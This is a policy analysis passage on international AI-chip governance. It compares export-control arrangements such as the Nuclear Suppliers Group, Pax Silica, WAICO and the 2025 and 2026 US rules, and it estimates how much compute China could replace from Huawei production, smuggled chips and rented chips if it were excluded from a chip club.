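The Nuclear Suppliers Group comes closer to enforcement. Its founders began meeting after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Since 1992 the members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that put all their nuclear activities under international safeguards, which is a rule about conduct. Membership was open enough for China to join in 2004. The duties are unequal, however, because the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT do not have to accept full safeguards. IAEA inspectors check the buyers, but the members make the group's decisions by consensus, and politics affects them. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the safeguards condition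 although it had kept its weapons and never signed the NPT. China has since opposed India's application to join, and it supplied Pakistan with more reactors on the disputed ground that an older deal covered them. This precedent gives some support for admitting China to a chip club, but it also suggests that China would gain a veto. It is imperfect because China joined the group mainly as a seller of nuclear technology, whereas a chip club would first have to deal with it as a buyer.

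### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which set how many American AI chips each country could buy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), close allies faced almost no limits, while arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, stayed cut off. Most of the world fell into a middle group, where a company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence, and each country could receive 50,000 from 2025 to 2027. A government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement with the United States.

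Countries in the middle group got terms a little like a trading club's, because their access depended partly on conduct. Data-centre operators could exceed the limits if they met strict security standards and reported on their chips, and governments had a reason to adopt American safeguards. But the rule included no stated way for a country to move from the middle group into the favoured group, which excluded Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland.

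The Carnegie Endowment recommended telling governments that promotion was possible without specifying the reforms required, so that American negotiators would keep their leverage. That might get a better deal from a country that badly wanted chips, but it would do less to enforce a standard, because a government cannot work towards terms it has not seen.

The duties were also unequal. The United States set no limit on its own chips, and American cloud companies that wanted trusted status had to keep most of their advanced chips in the country. They could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. Whether a well-guarded data centre is in Ohio or Poland has no obvious bearing on safety, but it does matter to a policy for keeping control of AI.

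For China the rule was an export control. For the middle group it might have become more than that, but in May 2025, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A government that had started changing its laws in January to earn a larger allowance would have lost the offer within four months. To lead any future club, the United States would have to persuade other governments that the club's terms would survive an election.

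### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. The new restriction depends on where the company renting the chips has its headquarters. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies to chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to a company that is based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by renting through a Dutch subsidiary.

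"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' peak speed. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators must combine the totals for data centres that are networked to work as one, so a Chinese customer cannot stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of ten linked sites. The control also applies if an operator later changes how the chips are used, for example by replacing a Thai customer with a Chinese one. Operators whose data centres already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies.

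The rule separately requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

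For Chinese companies, the rule clearly fails the first test. If a Chinese-owned lab with no history of accidents rented 1,000 chips in Singapore and opened its work to inspectors, its supplier would still need a licence because the lab's parent company is headquartered in China. A careless lab with a British parent could rent the same chips without triggering the headquarters rule. The Commerce Department's stated aim, in the passage Johnson quotes, is to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models on American chips.

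The United States imposed its arms embargo on China in response to conduct, after the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. But nothing China did about AI safety would lift that embargo, so as a condition for buying chips it works much like a test of identity. Although a licence remains possible in principle, the American government alone decides whether to grant one.

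The five added countries are in a better position, because their governments can do something about smuggling. They would have a stronger incentive to do so if Washington promised to lift the requirement for any country that passed, say, two years of clean audits. The exemption for American buyers is harder to explain as a response to conduct, unless American companies are less likely to let chips leak. They may be, since the Commerce Department can punish them more easily. The department is taking public comments until January 2027, so some of these terms could change.

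### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Singapore helped found Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and signed its latest declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day the Commerce Department filed the rule requiring licences to send AI chips to Singapore. Membership in a trading club would have given Singapore access to the chips. Pax Silica does not promise its members access, although its founding declaration, as published by the Government of Lithuania, commits signatories to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

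Pax Silica began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026), and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on AI opportunity. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* instead lists 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The EU signed in June and committed to working with partners on AI and supply-chain security (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

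Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the effort, called it an "economic security coalition" at the Hudson Institute and said that it was recruiting partners with "unique capabilities". A country gets in because it has something to contribute, such as chip factories, minerals, money or ports. Membership does not depend on meeting an AI safety standard, so China could not qualify that way.

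The members have equal but slight duties. The declaration is not binding, though it recognises the importance of cooperating to enforce each member's own rules on sensitive technology. Bean reports complaints that the coalition is unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico. Bean still thinks it is the best-placed group for its purpose, but found few concrete results. One early project, the Panama-based Pax Pass, would modernise ports and customs, and Bean suggests that its real-time tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. A safety club would need similar tracking and customs systems to keep its registry accurate.

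The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 moves the coalition slightly closer to joint controls. All seven founding members signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and planned five working groups, on subjects including supply-chain security and safe places to invest, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). They also promised to work together to protect this technology from illicit transfers, but they created no trade bans or treaty obligations and left specific measures for later.

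A chip club could not rely on those ten alone, because Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, did not sign.

Chinese state media treated the signatories as a bloc. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called them "an exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration contains no trade bans, so "blockading" is a strong word for it, though the American controls behind it do restrict supply.

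In *Pax Silica*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, doubts that the coalition of the same name is meant to slow China down. It argues that Washington cares more about leading at the frontier and selling to large markets, and that the December 2025 decision to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 fits that strategy. This was a reasonable inference at the time, but Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China and the Commerce Department has restricted rentals. Pax Silica is best described as an economic coalition that could become an export-control bloc, though its members have not yet agreed to that role.

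### The letter about choosing sides

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed the AI opportunity statement that membership of Pax Silica might be incompatible with joining rival frameworks. The draft was undated and never named China, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), but it included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The Reuters report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), described the consequence as exclusion from the American coalition.

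Washington does not appear to have sent the letter. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), an opinion article, said on 9 November that the letter had not gone out and that its wording could still change. The article may only be repeating what Reuters found in August, so the department could have sent a version privately since then.

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both camps. It joined Pax Silica in June and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's rival body, in July, and remains in both. According to Alekeyev, Kazakhstan offers Washington a platform for promoting AI norms and offers Beijing its presence in WAICO. Kazakhstan has not commented publicly on the draft.

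Kazakhstan has practical reasons to stay in both the American and Chinese initiatives. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It also plans a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, including newer Nvidia models. But it launched one of its national language models with the Chinese company 01.AI. Washington, in turn, is interested in Kazakhstan's large reserves of the minerals that chips depend on.

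A threat to exclude Kazakhstan for joining WAICO would be about its membership, whether or not it had let any chips reach China. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), a summary on the site ChinaTechNews, reports an American official's argument that a country could not remain a credible partner in one camp while joining the other. Washington may reasonably worry about chips or minerals being diverted, but it could address that by asking for inspections and resale controls, which Kazakhstan could accept without leaving WAICO.

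It is also unclear what Kazakhstan would lose by leaving Pax Silica. Its access to Nvidia chips depends on American export licences, which leaving would not automatically cancel. The threat would become serious only if officials considered a country's memberships when deciding on licences. Pax Silica would then work as a bloc whose members get chips in return for staying away from China.

### China's own organisation

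Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that five more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July. The total had reached 38 by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

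When the Chinese foreign ministry announced in November that China's legislature had ratified the agreement, it still gave the number of founding members as 38. Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, reports that the ministry promised to focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in poorer countries. More countries are welcome to join.

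Official accounts of WAICO describe its aims much more fully than its members' duties. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the aims as international cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no obligation to meet a safety standard, admit inspectors or refuse trade with outsiders. On that description, WAICO is neither an enforcement club nor an export-control bloc. It excludes nobody from trade, so most of the five tests do not apply.

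Open membership also means that joining WAICO proves little about safety. Its members include Russia and Iran, both under American arms embargoes, as well as Brazil. If WAICO later acquired a standard and inspectors, it could compete with an American-led club by certifying countries the club had rejected, and China could supply those countries with any chips it had to spare.

Indonesia and Brazil belong to WAICO and are also among the five countries for which Washington now requires licences. This is probably not punishment for joining, because Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, is on the same list. The Carnegie Endowment had also reported by May 2025 that the administration planned controls on Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. Officials in Jakarta may still suspect a connection, and only a published test based on smuggling would settle the question.

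### What the choice of legal defence would signal

WTO rules normally stop members from banning exports to one another or treating one member worse than the rest, so a chip club would need an exception. If it relied on the exception for protecting life and health, it would have to show that it would sell to China if China met the standard. The national security exception has no such condition and lets a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security, in circumstances such as an international emergency. A WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review whether such an emergency existed, but the United States maintains that each country judges for itself. When China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States answered that they were a security matter that the WTO could not resolve. A club that relied on national security alone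 would suggest that it did not expect to have to justify treating China differently. Citing security is not proof of this, because a club with a fair standard might include it as a fallback. Supporters of the Kimberley Process took a more open approach and asked the WTO for a waiver, which the other members granted in 2003. China could probably block a waiver for a chip club, so the club's members would have to offer terms that China could accept.

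### The cases and the proposals compared

On paper, the published proposals are much closer to enforcement than any existing arrangement is. Trager and colleagues, Belfield, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI would all exclude states mainly for what they do. The doubts are mostly about how a state would join. China's path to membership is uncertain or distant in every proposal except MIRI's draft, where China would be a founder.

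Amodei's coalition is the hardest to classify. Its entry standards sound like rules about conduct, but China's leaders may regard the one against AI-powered repression as a demand to change their system of government. A democracy with weak safety laws could meet the standards and join, but for China under its present government the coalition would work as an export-control bloc.

Most of the states that could start a chip club are already in Pax Silica. To become an enforcement club, that coalition would need a safety standard, a certifier that its members did not control, and a promise to license chip exports to every certified state. The promise would be the hardest of these, because the United States would have to give up the headquarters test for any Chinese company covered by a valid certificate. CoCom's history is discouraging here, since its members brought Russia into the successor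 arrangement only after the Cold War ended.

The table applies the tests from the point of view of the state most likely to be excluded, which is China for the chip arrangements.

| Arrangement | Conduct or identity? | Real way in? | Same duties? | Who judges? | What ends exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Conduct | Yes; Congo and Lebanon both returned | Yes, on paper | Members, after expert visits | Repairing the controls |
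| CoCom | Identity | No | Yes, unevenly enforced | Members, unanimously | A change of political system or alignment |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Mostly conduct | Yes; China joined in 2004 | No; five nuclear powers are exempt from full safeguards | IAEA inspectors, then members by consensus | Accepting full safeguards, or a political exemption |
| Diffusion rule (2025) | Identity for China, partly conduct for the middle group | None for China | No | United States | An American decision |
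| November 2026 rule | Identity (headquarters) | Only by American licence | No | United States | An American decision |
| Pax Silica | Usefulness and alignment | By invitation | Yes, but not binding | Mainly the United States | No stated condition |
| WAICO | Excludes nobody from trade | Open to more countries | No trade duties reported | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Trager and colleagues | Conduct | Yes, but a certificate may not secure chips | Yes, for civilian AI | International organisation | Certification |
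| *Chips for Peace* | Conduct, perhaps also democracy | Uncertain for China | Yes | Not settled | Meeting the terms, if China is eligible |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Conduct, once the last stage begins | Yes, but late | Broadly | International agency | Reassessment after compliance |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Conduct | Yes; China would be a founder | Same limits, but two members hold vetoes | Technical body, subject to those vetoes | Joining and accepting monitoring |
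| Amodei's coalition | Conduct, including how a state governs | Remote for China | Broadly | Not settled | Meeting standards on safety and repression |

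## How much computing power China would have outside the club

Exclusion puts pressure on China only if it leaves the country short of compute. The size of the shortage depends on what share of the lost compute China can replace by making chips, smuggling them or renting them abroad. China can also keep using the chips it already has for a while.

Analysts add these sources together in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. A chip with half its rated speed counts as half an H100. The measure ignores software, where Chinese chips are weak, and memory speed, where they compare better.

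### The chips China already has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, counting legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has on paper overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, mainly because official Nvidia exports paused after the United States tightened its controls on the H20.

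Old chips add little to the total. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted them in October 2022, but together they have only as much computing power as about 62,000 H100s. The rest of China's stock will also shrink relative to new chip sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, an order that made up 10% of world sales when China placed it would equal 4% of sales a year later and 1.6% a year after that. An excluded China could keep its existing AI services running for years, but its stock would soon be of little help in developing frontier AI.

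### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend line is the best guide to what China could produce alone. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia would ship. Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could get for the chips, and the result matches the shipments Huawei was expecting, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

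SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now fabricates most of Huawei's logic dies. It has no EUV machines, so it prints fine features with older equipment in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage in density through 2030.

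SMIC can probably make enough dies, even if they are not very good. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production. It calculated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of a conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. Official Chinese figures are harder to use. Tao reported that SMIC's total capacity rose to about 1.12 million wafers a month in September, but that figure converts everything to small eight-inch wafers and includes older processes.

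High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted their export to China in December 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascends use Chinese HBM, while 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in quantity. The rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

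CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM, it could make only about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

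By then the weakness of each chip will matter more than the shortage of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and Epoch AI expects that to fall to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold.

Estimates of the Ascends' performance vary with the task. At eight-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, Epoch AI rates the newest Ascend 950 at half an H100. Tom's Hardware places one version of the same chip between the H100 and the H200. Part of the gap between these estimates may come from the four-bit format in which Huawei advertises its speed, which the two Nvidia chips do not natively support, so Epoch AI's comparison is safer. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that DeepSeek's researchers found an older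 Ascend, the 910C, performed 60% as well as an H100.

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. According to Tom's Hardware, CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. Large systems also need good software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

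Running a finished model is easier than training one, because it often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's best Ascend chip may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar, if Huawei charges about $20,000 for it. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst whom Tao quotes, says that chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon can already run models for many tasks. China could therefore probably replace a larger share of its lost computing power for using AI than for training the most advanced models.

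### A Chinese EUV machine

A working Chinese EUV machine would remove SMIC's main handicap. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from prototype to commercial production. China can learn from ASML's example and has hired some of its former engineers, but it must also develop the precise mirrors and other parts that ASML buys from specialised suppliers.

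Epoch AI expects the Chinese effort to produce results only after 2030. Tao's sources in China are also cautious. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang says the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck.

Huawei plans to fit more transistors on each chip without EUV by stacking layers of logic, so SMIC would not have to print the transistors any smaller. The first Ascend built this way is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips two years earlier, on a much finer process, so stacking alone would not close the gap.

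### Licensed imports of the H200

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, after the US government began allowing sales in December 2025. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the licensed sales added less than 5% as much computing power as the chips Huawei made this year.

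China had bought far more of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. It imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States restricted it. The United States lifted that restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

Licensed imports do not raise the replacement share, because a club that excluded China would stop them. But its members could offer to allow these imports if China complied. CFR considers the H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China, so even an offer of older Nvidia chips could have some value as an incentive.

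### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have brought much more compute into China than licensed sellers have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute inside China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first collected indictments and press investigations, which covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated sales inside China from the number of grey-market sellers and the amount each one sold, which gave a median of 700,000. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods draw on some of the same press reports. Nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is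 detected, and Epoch AI's assumptions range from 10% to 80%.

SemiAnalysis has published an estimate that looks higher. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. The estimate comes from the firm's Accelerator Model, a commercial product that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. It excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts of power consumption into as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt per chip. Newer chips use more power than that, so the true number is probably lower, although each newer chip does the work of several H100s.

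*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the estimate on 4 December and added public trade statistics. It counts at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but units coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which SemiAnalysis considers too much for anything except AI hardware.

The trade figures make large-scale smuggling hard to deny, but they do not confirm 1.5 gigawatts. Grunewald mentions a separate case in which $2.5 billion of servers would have needed just over 100 megawatts. At that rate, $11 billion of servers would need about 440 megawatts, less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from trade that these statistics miss. Juniewicz's earlier and narrower count, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*,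 found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

### Rented chips

Remote access is the least certain source, because cloud companies do not publish how much compute their Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range from 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. King calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

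The supply of overseas chips that Chinese customers could rent was already tightening before the Commerce Department restricted rentals in November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. It also reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million, so Chinese buyers could not easily replace lost rentals with smuggled chips.

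The rule appears to be working so far. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this business may return once operators obtain licences. Nanos and colleagues point out that American law still lets Chinese companies build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

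### Adding the sources up

Calculating a replacement share also requires an estimate of how much compute China would buy if it had a certificate. Before the controls tightened in 2023, China accounted for roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If it bought the same share of Nvidia's output in 2026, that would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

The first row of the table adds up Huawei's output, smuggling at the 2025 rate and the low end of King's range for renting. The other rows count only Huawei's output, assuming that the club has stopped smuggling and renting. The 2030 rows use an optimistic case from Epoch AI, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. All amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

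| Year and assumptions | Purchases lost | Made up from other sources | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, smuggling and renting continue | 4.6 | 2.0 | 44% |
| 2026, both stop | 4.6 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 2028, Chinese memory only | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 2030, Nvidia's output stays at its 2028 level | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 2030, Nvidia's output doubles every year after 2028 | 80 | 15 | 19% |

The replacement share falls between 2026 and 2028, even though CXMT is expanding, because Huawei uses up its foreign memory and Nvidia's output roughly quadruples. The share in 2030 depends almost as much on Nvidia as on China. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing after 2028, so 75% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

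These shares could be too low. They leave out Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers, which Epoch AI expects to take about a third of CXMT's HBM by 2028. If those companies used the memory as well as Huawei does, total Chinese output would be about 50% higher. Chinese companies might also buy less than a fifth of Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If China could afford only a tenth of Nvidia's output, every share in the table would double, and the first would reach 88%.

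### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's ratios compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. The ratios leave out American companies' overseas data centres and those of American allies, so they understate how much compute a whole club would have.

Strict enforcement widens the gap from six-fold to 12-fold in 2027. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers but Washington still closes the unregulated channels, and the gap peaks at seven-fold that year. By 2030, the gap depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

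If enforcement doubles the gap in 2027 while American compute stays about the same, it must remove about half of the compute Chinese companies can use. This is consistent with Grunewald's estimate that almost half of it comes from smuggled and rented chips. Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage falls between Rhodium Group's two figures for 2027. King gives a larger gap, with China owning less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, but this excludes rented chips.

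Rhodium Group's ratios also give a rough replacement share, the fraction of its compute that China would keep after losing access to American chips. If American compute is the same in both scenarios, this share is the transactional ratio divided by the strict one. The last row below shows the case in which Jensen Huang is right that China builds chips quickly only when it cannot get American ones.

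| Chinese chip production | US lead in 2030 with access | US lead in 2030 with strict controls | Fraction China keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow in both cases | 5 times | 17 times | 29% |
| Fast in both cases | 3 times | 5 times | 60% |
| Slow with access, fast without | 5 times | 5 times | 100% |

If China were certified, it might be able to buy chips as well as rent them, so exclusion could deprive it of more computing power than this table suggests. The fractions are mostly higher than those in the previous table because they include chips that China already owns.

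Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely waver between the two scenarios, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

The third row of that table is the most important because of Huang's argument. If exclusion caused China to replace everything it had lost, the penalty would be gone by 2030.

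Some evidence supports a weaker version of that claim. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that tighter American controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that Chinese developers had begun to train some models on domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, this shift could reinforce itself, because labs that cannot get Nvidia chips have to run more of their work on Ascends, which exposes faults in Huawei's software that the company can then fix.

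A correlation cannot show how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls. Beijing's chip programmes predate the controls, and Beijing still favours domestic chipmakers when American chips are available, most clearly when it restricted the H20 just after Washington had allowed sales again. Tom's Hardware reports pressure on domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of Chinese demand. If Beijing turns away American chips when it can get them, selling more of them is unlikely to keep China dependent.

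A ban on finished AI chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, while a ban on EUV machines and foreign HBM limits what Huawei can sell them. Epoch AI's figures suggest that supply is holding Huawei back, so extra demand can help it only to a limited extent until CXMT and SMIC catch up. A club that withheld chips but kept selling chipmaking equipment would give Huawei more customers and help it supply them.

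The argument that exclusion would push China to replace foreign chips with its own gets stronger over a longer period. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites the technology writer Ben Thompson, who doubts that controls can hold back China in the long run. If the most important advances in AI take ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the restrictions will help China win in the long term, unless AI has a decisive effect sooner.

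Beijing's reluctance to buy foreign chips also weakens exclusion as a penalty. Chinese companies want the chips enough to pay $2.8 million for a rack. But the government decides whether the country joins a club, and it has repeatedly accepted a shortage of compute now in return for a stronger industry later, so it may value access much less than black-market prices imply. Its protest against the rental rule suggests that it still places some value on access.

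### Whether the other suppliers would hold

All these estimates assume that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep refusing China their most advanced goods, though the record is uneven. According to American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, American controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, so foreign companies were able to fill gaps that American suppliers had left.

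China can also retaliate. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), it holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, which are metals used in magnets, polishing powders and lasers. It is also the origin of more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), another Rhodium Group study, rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors.

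The United States has already backed down under this kind of pressure. In September 2025 it extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their measures for a year. An ally would find it hard to maintain restrictions that the United States had suspended.

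That autumn, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order in November. Even so, the Netherlands would probably keep EUV machines out of China, as it has since 2019, because ASML has plenty of other customers for them. Stopping sales and repairs of the older machines that SMIC uses would be harder, since China is one of ASML's biggest markets for those.

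In 2010 China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had arrested. Japan released the captain and then spent years developing other suppliers, though it still gets most of its rare earths from China. It is better prepared than most countries for another cutoff, and it could retaliate by withholding chemicals that Chinese chipmakers depend on heavily.

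South Korea may be the most exposed, because Samsung and SK hynix both run large memory factories in China. When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China cut back tourism to South Korea and shut many stores owned by Lotte, which had provided the site. South Korea kept the system but said in 2017 that it was not considering adding more.

A South Korean defection would also help China sooner than a Dutch one. A factory would need years to make good use of new EUV machines, but Huawei could put imported HBM into chips within months. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would rise from one million H100-equivalents to 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion, but companies could sell that much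 openly if their government allowed it. On the assumptions used above, the extra HBM would raise China's replacement share for 2028 from 5% to 55%.

Taiwan is the least likely to yield to a trade threat, because it relies on the United States for its defence. Taiwan has required licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025. China could threaten Taiwan with a blockade, but a blockade would also cut off China's own supply of Taiwanese chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States is.

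For now, scarcity also helps the suppliers resist pressure from China. The club could help them further by agreeing in advance to share rare-earth stockpiles and compensate any member that China singled out. Goujon and colleagues argue that the United States cannot match China's scale alone and needs to pool demand and production with its allies. A club would have to start doing this well before it excluded China, because new mines and refineries take years to build.

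### The participation condition over time

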